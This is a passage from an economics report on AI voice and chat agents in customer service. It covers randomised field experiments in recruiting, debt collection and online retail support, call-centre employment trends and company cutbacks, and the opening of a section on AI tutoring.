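A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that one weak part can ruin a whole piece of work. In a call centre, for example, a perfect explanation of a bill is worth nothing if the bill belongs to the wrong customer. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) therefore multiplies the quality of a job's tasks instead of adding them up. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

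In this model, automating one task gives the worker more time for the others. Suppose handling a dispute takes four equally long tasks: finding the account, working out what went wrong, choosing a remedy and explaining it. If software finds the account, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. If quality rises in proportion to time, their combined value is multiplied by (4/3)³, or about 2.4. The overall result would then be just as good even if the software found accounts at only 42 percent of the worker's quality. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it makes the tasks that still need them more valuable.

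This probably exaggerates the benefit for call centres. Doubling the time spent on an explanation rarely doubles its quality, and extra care does not improve a password reset. The benefit also depends on the employer letting the worker spend the saved time on the same caller. A company that shortens its target call time instead will need fewer workers unless more people call. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that displacement may be more direct in clerical work than in professions where judgement limits the quality of the result.

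When tasks depend on each other, a company may even automate one that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps and shows that a company may give AI such a task if AI can do the steps before and after it. The receptionist's decision whether to see a late patient is an example. If a voice agent can handle the rest of the call, the clinic may prefer a fixed fifteen-minute rule to stopping each call to ask her.

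## Field experiments with AI agents on real calls and chats

A few companies have randomly assigned real job applicants, borrowers or customers to either an AI agent or a human worker. The AI agents did slightly better than people at interviewing job applicants but clearly worse at getting borrowers to repay. These results come from real interactions, whereas the test calls described earlier had no real customers and the cost examples used invented numbers.

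### Interviewing job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the call-centre group Teleperformance. PSG was hiring customer service workers in the Philippines for American and European clients, in jobs paying $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the trial. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

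The AI interviewer was a voice agent of the older three-step kind. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. The agent and the recruiters used the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, career plans and past jobs, and both could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. The AI replaced recruiters only in the interview itself. A recruiter still reviewed each applicant's recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

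| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job a month after starting. Both differences are statistically significant, and both include the AI interviews that failed. In the transcripts, 5 percent of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7 percent of the interviews broke down for technical reasons.

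Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and gave them slightly higher scores (2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, among people who applied in person), so they may have been more lenient when they hadn't done the interview themselves. Leniency should have let in weaker workers, but this doesn't seem to have happened. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57 percent of the human group. The revised paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that workers hired from the AI group were no less productive. A month is still a short time in an industry where, by one US estimate, up to 60 percent of workers leave each year.

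The AI seems to have done better because it was more consistent. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Some of this gap arose because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that it asked everyone much the same things but still responded to individual answers. This made applicants easier to compare. They expect this consistency to help most where many workers collect the same kind of information, as PSG's 131 recruiters did in the trial, so a small company with one good interviewer might gain nothing.

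The recruiters had expected the opposite. In a survey, 61 percent predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower quality, and only 13 percent predicted better retention.

### What the applicants chose

Of the applicants who were offered a choice and made one, 78 percent picked the AI. Many may have done so to save time rather than because they liked dealing with a machine, since the AI could interview them at any hour, including right after they got the invitation. The share was 82 percent among people applying remotely but 69 percent among those who had already come to a recruitment centre, where a recruiter was presumably closer at hand. If remote applicants didn't choose in time, the AI agent phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, which could also have raised the share who picked it.

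Fourteen percent of invited applicants completed a survey about their interviews. Those interviewed by AI found the interview less natural than those interviewed by humans did, but they were about as willing to recommend the company to a friend, and fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent).

Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, so an employer could hold that choice against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper in which Jabarian and Pëllum Reshidi model what happens when employers treat the choice as a clue to ability. In their model, strong applicants gain, and weak ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

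### Time, money and a possible conflict of interest

The AI reached applicants sooner, but it didn't speed up hiring. Among remote applicants who were hired, the median time between interview and offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group, because PSG's recruiters waited longer to review interviews they hadn't done themselves. The AI group took 22 days from application to first day at work, and the human group took 19.

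The savings depend heavily on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 where wages are low, as in the Philippines, and $6.37 where they are high. An AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier, and they assume a further $10,000 to set up the system. With the cheapest AI, an employer in a low-wage country breaks even after 8,475 interviews, and one in a high-wage country after 1,972. With the most expensive AI, the employer in the low-wage country never breaks even. These are rough estimates, not figures from PSG's accounts, and they don't seem to include any extra time recruiters spend reviewing.

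PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. On 1 August 2025, after the trial ended, Jabarian became PSG's Chief AI Economist, an unpaid advisory post, and began a renewed five-year research partnership with the company. PSG uses the AI interviewer in its own business, so it has an interest in a favourable result. The counts of offers and job starts are hard to bias, and the researchers registered the trial before it began. Their explanation of why the AI did better is more open to bias because it depends on how they classified the transcripts.

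### Collecting overdue debts

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender's calls to borrowers who were behind on their loans, in cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022. Unlike job applicants, who usually want to answer an interviewer's questions, these borrowers would often rather not hear from the caller. The lender's AI was much more primitive than PSG's. It sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script in an obviously synthetic voice.

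The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). In one group, the AI made the calls from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. In the other, people made all the calls. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount each group repaid, counting later payments slightly less.

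By day 5, borrowers called by the AI had repaid 12 percentage points less of what they owed than borrowers called by people, a shortfall of 24 percent. After people took over from the AI, the gap shrank to 2 points on day 10 and 0.8 points on day 30. After a year it was still 0.7 points, or about 1 percent of the money collected.

The one percent difference is small, but only four days of AI calls caused it. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 points higher than the 60 percent among borrowers whom only people had called.

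Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI does a kind of harm that an ineffective human call doesn't. To test this, they looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced caller. These borrowers also repaid less at first, but most of the difference disappeared within days. This isn't conclusive, because even those calls worked much better than the AI's, and a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

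A second comparison shows what happens when people don't take over from the AI. The lender left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people by the sixth day. Debts just below and just above this line are very similar, so the difference in repayment is probably due to the caller. Repayment was 9 points lower with the AI after a month and about 5 points lower after a year. Among borrowers with good credit scores, the gap was only about 2 points. Many of them may have just forgotten to pay and needed only a reminder, even from a machine.

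### Why the AI collected less

Choi and colleagues' main explanation concerns borrowers' promises to pay. Human and AI callers both tried to get borrowers to say when they would pay, because people dislike breaking their word. On the first call they answered, borrowers who spoke to the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to make a promise and 18 points less likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human. Borrowers who did promise the AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human.

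People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, but the AI may also have been bad at asking. Its conversations were 31 seconds shorter after adjusting for the time of day, and it ended the call if a borrower shouted or said something that didn't fit its categories. The figures on kept promises can't show which explanation is right, because the borrowers who made promises to the AI may have differed from those who made them to a human caller.

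Other explanations account for only part of the gap. Borrowers didn't hang up on the AI sooner. Human callers left less time between calls, which explains about 1.7 points of an 8.8-point gap on the first day of calling. They also phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues more often, but the AI still collected about 9 points less after April 2022, when the lender stopped making such calls in the first few days.

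An earlier experiment with sales calls, cited by Choi and colleagues, provides evidence that the caller's identity matters. An AI caller's success rate fell by 80 percent if it began by disclosing that it was an AI.

Improving the AI didn't clearly help the lender. Between the first and fourth versions in the study, the amount collected in the first five days rose by 3 points. But the human callers who took over on the sixth day collected about 2 points less, and the total hardly changed. The better AI had apparently collected money that the callers would have collected the next day anyway, leaving them with harder cases.

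The AI saved money on salaries. After subtracting salary costs, Choi and colleagues found no significant long-run difference for the average case, but the lender still lost money by using the AI first on larger debts. They left out the cost of hiring, training and managing more than 2,000 callers, and the cost of developing the software. Including the first would favour the AI, and including the second would favour people.

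A current voice agent would sound far more natural and could respond to a borrower's circumstances, but it might concede too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the financial company Ant Group, tested language models on debt negotiations and found that they conceded more than human negotiators did. A lender could lose as much from an agent that agrees to every request for more time as from one that can't get a borrower to promise to pay.

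### Customer service chats with a worker standing by

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent in text chats on its shopping platform Taobao. The handover was closer to a normal one than in the debt experiment, where people took over on a fixed day. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Taobao experiment, which involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. One of the researchers works at Alibaba.

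Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the AI, while the other 345 continued to handle every chat themselves. The AI could take only standardised requests, which made up less than a tenth of all chats. Supervisors could step in at any time, and a program also passed them chats when the AI was stuck or the customer was getting annoyed. They handled all their other chats as before.

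Chats got shorter on average, but customers gave clearly lower ratings to the kind of chat the AI could take. Customers rated only 17 percent of all chats, so these scores may not represent the typical customer. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week may be a better measure of whether the service worked. That share changed little and was high throughout the experiment, at 43 percent.

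When the AI handed over a chat because it couldn't solve a problem, the worker solved it and quality held up. Handovers worked much less well when the AI made them because the customer was frustrated. By then the customer's mood was often hard to repair, and workers also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and doing less to find information and offer solutions. Results were better when workers stepped in on their own judgement, usually earlier.

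Pay may have contributed to this. Alibaba paid workers for standardised chats by the number they handled, but for other chats it also multiplied their pay by a quality bonus. Workers who took over a standardised chat with an angry customer therefore had little financial reason to spend long on it. But the same rule applied when they took over only because the AI was stuck, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

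The other chats, in which the AI took no part, also improved. Supervising workers switched away from them less often, probably because the AI had taken some of the routine work. Across all chats combined, service became faster with no material change in quality, but these totals don't show that customers with simple requests were less satisfied.

This changes the earlier cost formula, which assumed that a failed attempt costs the company only the price of the attempt and the worker's usual time. If the customer arrives angry, the worker's part of the call may take longer or go worse than if no AI agent had answered. It may be cheaper to hand over more calls, and sooner, even though this lowers the resolution rate.

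### Medicare lines and telephone surveys

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, gives its members 54 days each autumn to change their plans. Insurance brokers get far more calls than usual during this period. Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Take Over Insurance Hotlines*, reports that the broker eHealth used a voice agent to screen callers before they spoke to a salesperson, and to answer the phone after hours. The agent answered every call. Callers screened by the agent showed 27 percent more interest in buying than those screened by people, and 77 percent were satisfied. eHealth later also used the agent for billing questions and application tracking.

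These results are much weaker evidence than the experiments. Yesil doesn't say how many people called or how eHealth decided who would speak to the agent. If the agent took more of the evening calls, its callers may have been different from the start. Callers who were interested in buying also didn't necessarily enroll, and those who enrolled didn't necessarily end up with a suitable plan. The answer rate is the most believable figure, since software can take many calls at once, and in a short enrollment period answering more calls may matter more than having better conversations. But the answer rate does not show that older people are happy to deal with a machine. Nearly a quarter of callers were not satisfied, and the report gives no comparable figure for the human screeners.

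Telephone surveys look well suited to voice agents because interviewers read out fixed questions and researchers want everyone to hear the same wording. Consistency, which seems to have given the AI its advantage at PSG, is even more useful here. But people who answer a survey have less reason to stay on the line than job applicants do. Five percent of PSG's applicants refused to talk to an AI, and the share could be much higher among people called for a survey.

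A high refusal rate would be a problem even if the calls cost almost nothing. At PSG, the applicants who chose the AI had different test scores from those who chose a person. If people willing to talk to an AI also have different political views or health problems from those who refuse, a survey can give the wrong answer no matter how many calls the pollster makes. To test for such differences, researchers would need to randomly assign telephone numbers to AI and human interviewers, then compare who completes the survey as well as how many do.

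### What separates the successes from the failures

The most obvious difference between the job interviews and the debt calls is that applicants were asked for information, which it helped them to give, while borrowers were asked for money. If this difference is what matters, voice agents should do well at taking insurance claims or asking patients about their symptoms before an appointment, and badly at persuading customers not to cancel a contract. At the medical clinic, an agent could collect a new patient's history but might fail to persuade a nervous one to keep an appointment. People phoned eHealth because they were already interested in a plan, so screening them was more like a job interview than debt collection.

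The AI debt caller was less successful than the AI job interviewer, even though it followed a stricter script. The difference is that PSG could write down beforehand what a complete interview contained, so an agent that had covered the 14 topics and recorded the answers had done most of its job. A lender can't tell from a list of topics when a borrower has been persuaded. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

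It also matters who notices an agent's mistakes and who is harmed by them. An agent can look successful partly because its mistakes harm people outside the company. At PSG, a recruiter checked each interview before making a decision, and the company had plenty of other applicants if a call broke down. The applicant may have lost a chance at a job, but this hardly shows up in PSG's results. The lender, by contrast, lost money whenever a call failed. On Taobao, much of the burden fell on customers, who had to explain their problem again to a worker.

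The experiments also used different technology, which makes every comparison between them uncertain. The debt calls used a scripted system from 2021 and 2022, Alibaba's agent was a language model from 2024, and PSG's interviews took place in 2025. A newer agent could probably avoid some of the scripted system's faults, such as ending the call when a borrower complained. But better speech won't help much if borrowers don't feel bound by a promise to a machine. A lender could test this by randomly assigning borrowers to a current voice agent or a human caller, and having both ask some borrowers only for information about their finances and others for a promise to pay.

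## Call-centre jobs since the arrival of conversational AI

US employers had about 2,880,000 customer service representatives in May 2022 and 2,726,000 in May 2024, a fall of 5 percent. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but AI probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Companies were also moving calls to cheaper countries and simple requests to websites, and few of them then had an AI agent that could complete a call.

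These counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. They peaked at 2,919,000 in 2019, fell during the pandemic and had mostly recovered by 2022. In 2024 the count was still slightly above the 2016 figure. The survey combines three years of responses, so a sharp fall shows up late.

In 2022, the Bureau projected some decline because it expected self-service to spread. But by its later count, jobs disappeared about six times as fast as projected between 2022 and 2025. Data revisions probably can't explain so large a difference.

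### Websites, offshoring or AI

Self-service is the least convincing explanation for a sudden drop. Companies have added telephone menus, chatbots and help pages for years, yet the number of agents worldwide stayed between 15 and 17 million for a decade or more, according to Smart Customer Service's *Whither the Agent Amid AI's Rising Popularity?*. One reason was that online channels brought in customers who would previously have given up.

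Offshoring is a more plausible explanation. Companies in consumer-facing industries outsource an average of 62 percent of their contact centres, and half of those outsourced centres use cheaper workers abroad, according to Forrester figures in Smart Customer Service. When a US company moves 100 jobs to Manila, the US count falls by 100 but the world total stays the same, so a fall in the world total would suggest another cause.

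*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62. The decline began in high-income countries. But call-centre employment also stalled or shrank after ChatGPT's launch in middle-income countries, where offshored jobs would go, while other office work there kept growing. The two had moved together before the launch.

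This is fairly good evidence that offshoring is not the only cause, although data of this kind often come from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers may not have. In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) reports a more optimistic forecast from the research firm Cavell. Cavell expects the number of human agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029, but thinks it would grow by a further 1.9 million without automation.

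In August 2026, Goldman Sachs economists estimated that call-centre employment was 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent in Canada and 27 percent in Germany, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. These figures compare actual employment with what earlier growth would have produced, so they do not mean that 39 percent of US call-centre jobs have gone. Offshoring would also cause such a shortfall.

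Another result from the same research suggests that AI explains only part of the 39 points. City AM's *Goldman* reports that across the whole workforce, 10 percent more exposure to AI was associated with headcount growth 0.1 percentage points lower per year. If that relationship held at every level of exposure, a fully exposed occupation would lose about one point of growth a year, or four points since 2022. Call centres may well be worse affected than this average implies, because they can already buy software that does the job, but the effect on them would have to be far larger than average to account for all 39 points.

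### Young workers and the payroll study

About half of customer service agents leave within a year, according to McKinsey figures in Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. A call centre that stops replacing them could halve its staff in about a year without dismissing anyone. Layoff counts therefore miss much of the change in staffing in this industry, and hiring figures are a better indicator.

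Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

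The 19 percent is an average across many occupations, not a figure for call centres. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues name customer support and software development as occupations where young people's employment has declined substantially.

Critics have proposed other causes for the decline. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that part of the fall is a return to normal. Compared with the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, which leaves 17 points that the end of the pandemic boom can't explain. Accounting for rising interest rates hardly changes the result, but accounting for the share of workers with degrees shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 points to 9. Education is a weaker explanation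 for call centres, which usually don't require a degree. In occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs still declined while the least exposed ones grew.

The national data don't match. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and that 2-point gap could be due to chance. ADP's sample contains few small firms, so it may describe companies with big call centres better than it describes the economy as a whole.

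Offshoring could also account for much of the decline in call-centre jobs, because they are among the easiest to move abroad. It isn't the general explanation, since the gap appeared even in occupations that people can't do from home, which companies can't easily send abroad.

### The Philippines and India

Call-centre employment in the Philippines, the largest centre for outsourced calls, rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Fortune, May 2026). If AI were already replacing call-centre workers on a large scale, one would expect to see it there. Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States.

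Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. He argues that if AI makes each call cheaper, companies will pay for more calls.

The growth figures from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines don't establish the paradox, because they cover its whole industry, including software and back-office work. Most of the growth also came before companies had capable AI agents, when low wages alone were enough to attract work. Evidence for the paradox would have to show that the price of a call fell and that companies then bought many more calls.

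Slok also points to falling unemployment. According to Rogelberg's August update, the Philippine rate fell from 9 percent in 2021 to about 5 percent in July 2026, and India's fell from about 7 to 6 percent. But the Philippine industry provides only 3.8 percent of the country's jobs, according to AMRO, an economic research organisation for East and Southeast Asia. If it dismissed a tenth of its workers and none of them found other work, unemployment would rise by about 0.4 points, which recovery from the pandemic could easily hide. India has hundreds of millions of workers, so its national rate is even less informative.

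The industry's own targets are more useful. The association published them in a 2022 plan and cut them in July 2026. The table combines AMRO's figures for 2024 with those Sellers reports for later years. The last column is revenue divided by the number of workers, assuming the low revenue forecast goes with the low jobs forecast.

| Year | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
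| 2024 | $38 billion | 1.8 million | $21,100 |
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high forecast | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low forecast | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

The industry is still growing, but in the low forecast it would have fewer workers in 2028 than in 2025. The association's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what buyers want and competition from other countries. The association cut its revenue and jobs forecasts by almost the same proportion, so it seems to expect less work to arrive, perhaps because foreign clients will automate calls before they reach Manila. If it mainly expected AI to help each Filipino worker handle more calls, it would have cut the jobs forecast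 more than the revenue forecast. Philippine companies wouldn't report jobs lost to their clients' automation as AI layoffs. Fortune (2025) reports that only about 8 percent of companies in a late-2024 survey by the association had cut staff.

### What companies have done

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, work equal to that of 700 full-time agents. That figure is a conversion from chats into workers, not a count of people who lost their jobs. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The case shows that software could handle most of one company's chats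 in 2024, and the limited return to human staff does not prove that the automation failed.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank apologised, admitted its assessment had been wrong and let the workers keep their jobs. The reversal shows only that the bank had misjudged how much work its bot could save in 2025.

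By 2026 the same bank had automated much more of its text chat. *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (Carey, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the bank had cut hundreds of contractors from a support centre in Johannesburg. The bank said in May that its chat platform resolved almost nine in ten conversations without a worker. Over six months it also added more than 140 roles in its Australian contact centres. Cutting low-paid workers abroad while hiring better-paid ones at home is the reverse of offshoring, so this is the clearest of the cases for AI as a cause. It also fits the earlier cost example, in which low wages protect workers only while the AI agent is mediocre.

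Salesforce, a business software company, cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. "I need less heads," its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025, as Rogelberg reports. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to credit them with the reduction. The cut also may not have meant 4,000 dismissals, because companies can move staff to other work.

Uber's cut, reported on 22 July 2026, affected 10 percent of its customer support operation. A spokesperson said the aim was to simplify operations, have staff work together in person more and "continue to embrace AI", so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the jobs AI replaced. AI's role at Hyatt is also unclear. The hotel group cut 30 percent of its in-house support staff in the Americas in 2025 and is automating booking changes, but told reporters that the two were unrelated. According to Carey, Microsoft's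 support workforce, including contractors, has shrunk from about 50,000 to 40,000 "in recent years", which is long enough for several causes to have contributed.

Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, is moving more slowly. On 24 September 2026 it announced a gradual rollout of a voice agent built with Sierra, whose τ-Voice results appeared earlier. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* reports that the agent handles only calls about selected broadband faults, a small share of all calls, and that customers can still reach a person. The company has published no results, so the rollout shows only that it considers the technology good enough to try on real faults.

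Companies that make the news are unlikely to be typical. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* that only 21 percent of the 275 customer service leaders in a Gartner survey said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut an average of 16.7 percent. If all the organisations were the same size, the overall cut would be 0.21 × 16.7, or about 3.5 percent of the workforce. That is close to the modest global fall in Revelio Labs' data and far below the cuts at Salesforce.

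### Has the fall only begun?

Forrester, a market research company, predicts that AI will eliminate 49 percent of current customer service jobs by 2030. Bloomberg reported the forecast in July 2026, according to Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026). HR Dive reports that Forrester expects the deepest cuts where customers ask many simple questions. Forrester also expects new technical jobs supervising the AI agents, so the net loss would be smaller than 49 percent.

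For half the jobs to go between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, employment would have to shrink by about 16 percent a year. Revelio Labs' global count has fallen by about 2 percent a year since its peak. Forrester's own *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place" and that many contact centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. Some can't connect an AI agent to their old computer systems, and others handle requests where a mistake would be too costly. But it also reports that US job advertisements for customer service are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while job advertisements overall are above theirs.

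Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer service software company Level AI, told Carey that he expects call-centre jobs to decline by 10 to 30 percent over five to ten years. If the present rate continues, they will fall by roughly 10 percent in five years and 19 percent in ten. The actual fall will probably be larger, because Revelio Labs found the steepest drop in the most recent quarter and the best voice agents improved greatly during 2026.

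Goldman Sachs also expects more to come. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the bank's economists listed customer service among the fields where AI is holding back employment. They counted 208,000 layoffs across all industries that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that employers don't refill. But companies now rarely announce layoffs that they attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

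Goldman's explanation is that companies tend to save automation layoffs for recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). This could be right, but it is hard to test until a recession comes, since there would be few layoffs now whether larger layoffs are delayed or aren't coming. It also applies less to call centres than to most workplaces, because so many people leave every year that a call centre can shrink in good times by hiring less.

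### An AI assistant that helped beginners

The best-known evidence that AI helps call-centre workers comes from before ChatGPT. *Generative AI at Work* (circulated in 2023, published in 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, examines a software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant read customers' text chats and suggested replies, which workers could use, change or ignore.

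The company introduced the tool to different teams at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. EconoTimes reports that the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by an average of 15 percent across 5,172 agents. The 2023 version of the study put the increase at 14 percent. Beginners and less skilled agents gained most. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

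Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the assistant had learned what the best workers wrote and suggested it to the others. In 2021 a worker had to choose and check each reply, but an AI agent that can send the reply and make the refund itself doesn't need a beginner to pass on its answers. AI may well have made beginners more productive at first and now be making it harder for them to get hired, which would fit the decline among young workers in the payroll data.

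If each worker solves 15 percent more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 13 percent fewer worker hours (1 − 1/1.15). An autonomous agent that finishes half of all calls would cut those hours by 50 percent, assuming the calls are equally long. The experiment measured neither of these effects on jobs, and it can't show how often an agent working alone would make mistakes.

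### The work left to people

When software handles the easy calls, workers spend more of the day on the hard ones. According to EconoTimes, Amanda Jones, who studies work at King's College London, told CNBC that routine calls can give workers a short mental rest between difficult ones. Losing the routine calls could make the job more tiring even if the number of calls per worker falls. In a 2025 survey of 300 British contact-centre managers, 52.6 percent said workloads had risen over the past year, up from 42 percent in the previous survey. The managers weren't asked whether AI was the reason, and they may judge workloads differently from the workers who answer the calls.

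Workers report mixed experiences. A credit-card worker told CNBC that AI gives her more time for each customer, while a telecoms worker in Cardiff said she writes her own notes when the AI-generated ones contain errors. The second worker now also has to check the AI's work, which may not count towards her targets.

AI also makes supervision easier. According to *Communications of the ACM*, contact centres use it to transcribe calls, suggest what workers should do next and manage the workforce. A supervisor who once listened to a few recordings a month could now have software score every call. Paul Quintos, a political economist at the University of the Philippines, says in *How AI is changing call centers in the Philippines* that AI raises workers' output with "little to no improvement" in their wages and adds to the pressure "to perform like machines".

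Pay hasn't risen to match the harder work, at least in the United States. Forrester finds that growth in customer service salaries has stagnated since May 2025. Autor and Thompson's model predicts higher pay for the remaining workers when machines take over the easy tasks, so either the increase hasn't happened yet or AI is also taking some of the expert work. The stagnation may be worse than it looks, because if employers hire fewer beginners, average pay should go up even if nobody gets a raise.

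Revelio Labs found that half of the workers who left call centres in middle-income countries moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent.

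## Tutoring

Tutoring depends on the pupil's own effort, unlike call-centre tasks such as correcting a bill. AI agents can now do much of the teaching in a tutoring session about as well as people do, but they have had far less success at getting pupils to make an effort. This limits how many tutors they can replace.

Suppose a twelve-year-old writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Her tutor has to work out that she added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately, explain why the answer can't be right (2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with), and pick a new sum that will show whether she has understood. He also has to keep her from giving up and report her progress to her parents or school.

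A language model can usually spot this kind of mistake in a typed answer, but not in working on paper that it doesn't see. Its explanations are mostly accurate. In a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 messages the AI drafted. Eedi had made the diagnosis easier by giving the AI an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

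Ordinary software has long chosen a student's next problem based on earlier answers, and newer methods may do it better. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI tutor that learned to personalise its teaching raised exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations. Changing the tutor's style among strict drill, guided discovery and a chatty "learning buddy" made no detectable difference. Reporting is also easy to automate. Khan Academy's *Built in the Open* describes dashboards that show teachers and administrators how much each class and student practises.

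Text is enough for all of this, but a pupil learning to read aloud or speak a language needs a voice tutor. Amira, an AI reading tutor, listens to children read and corrects them as they go. Education Week (2025) found the research on such tools for young children inconclusive. In March, Boston University (2026) picked Amira from 32 applicants for an independent randomised trial. *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which speech recognition had particular trouble with young and non-native speakers, who most need the practice. An avatar would add a face to the same tutor, but the main trials didn't use one.

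### How much human tutors help

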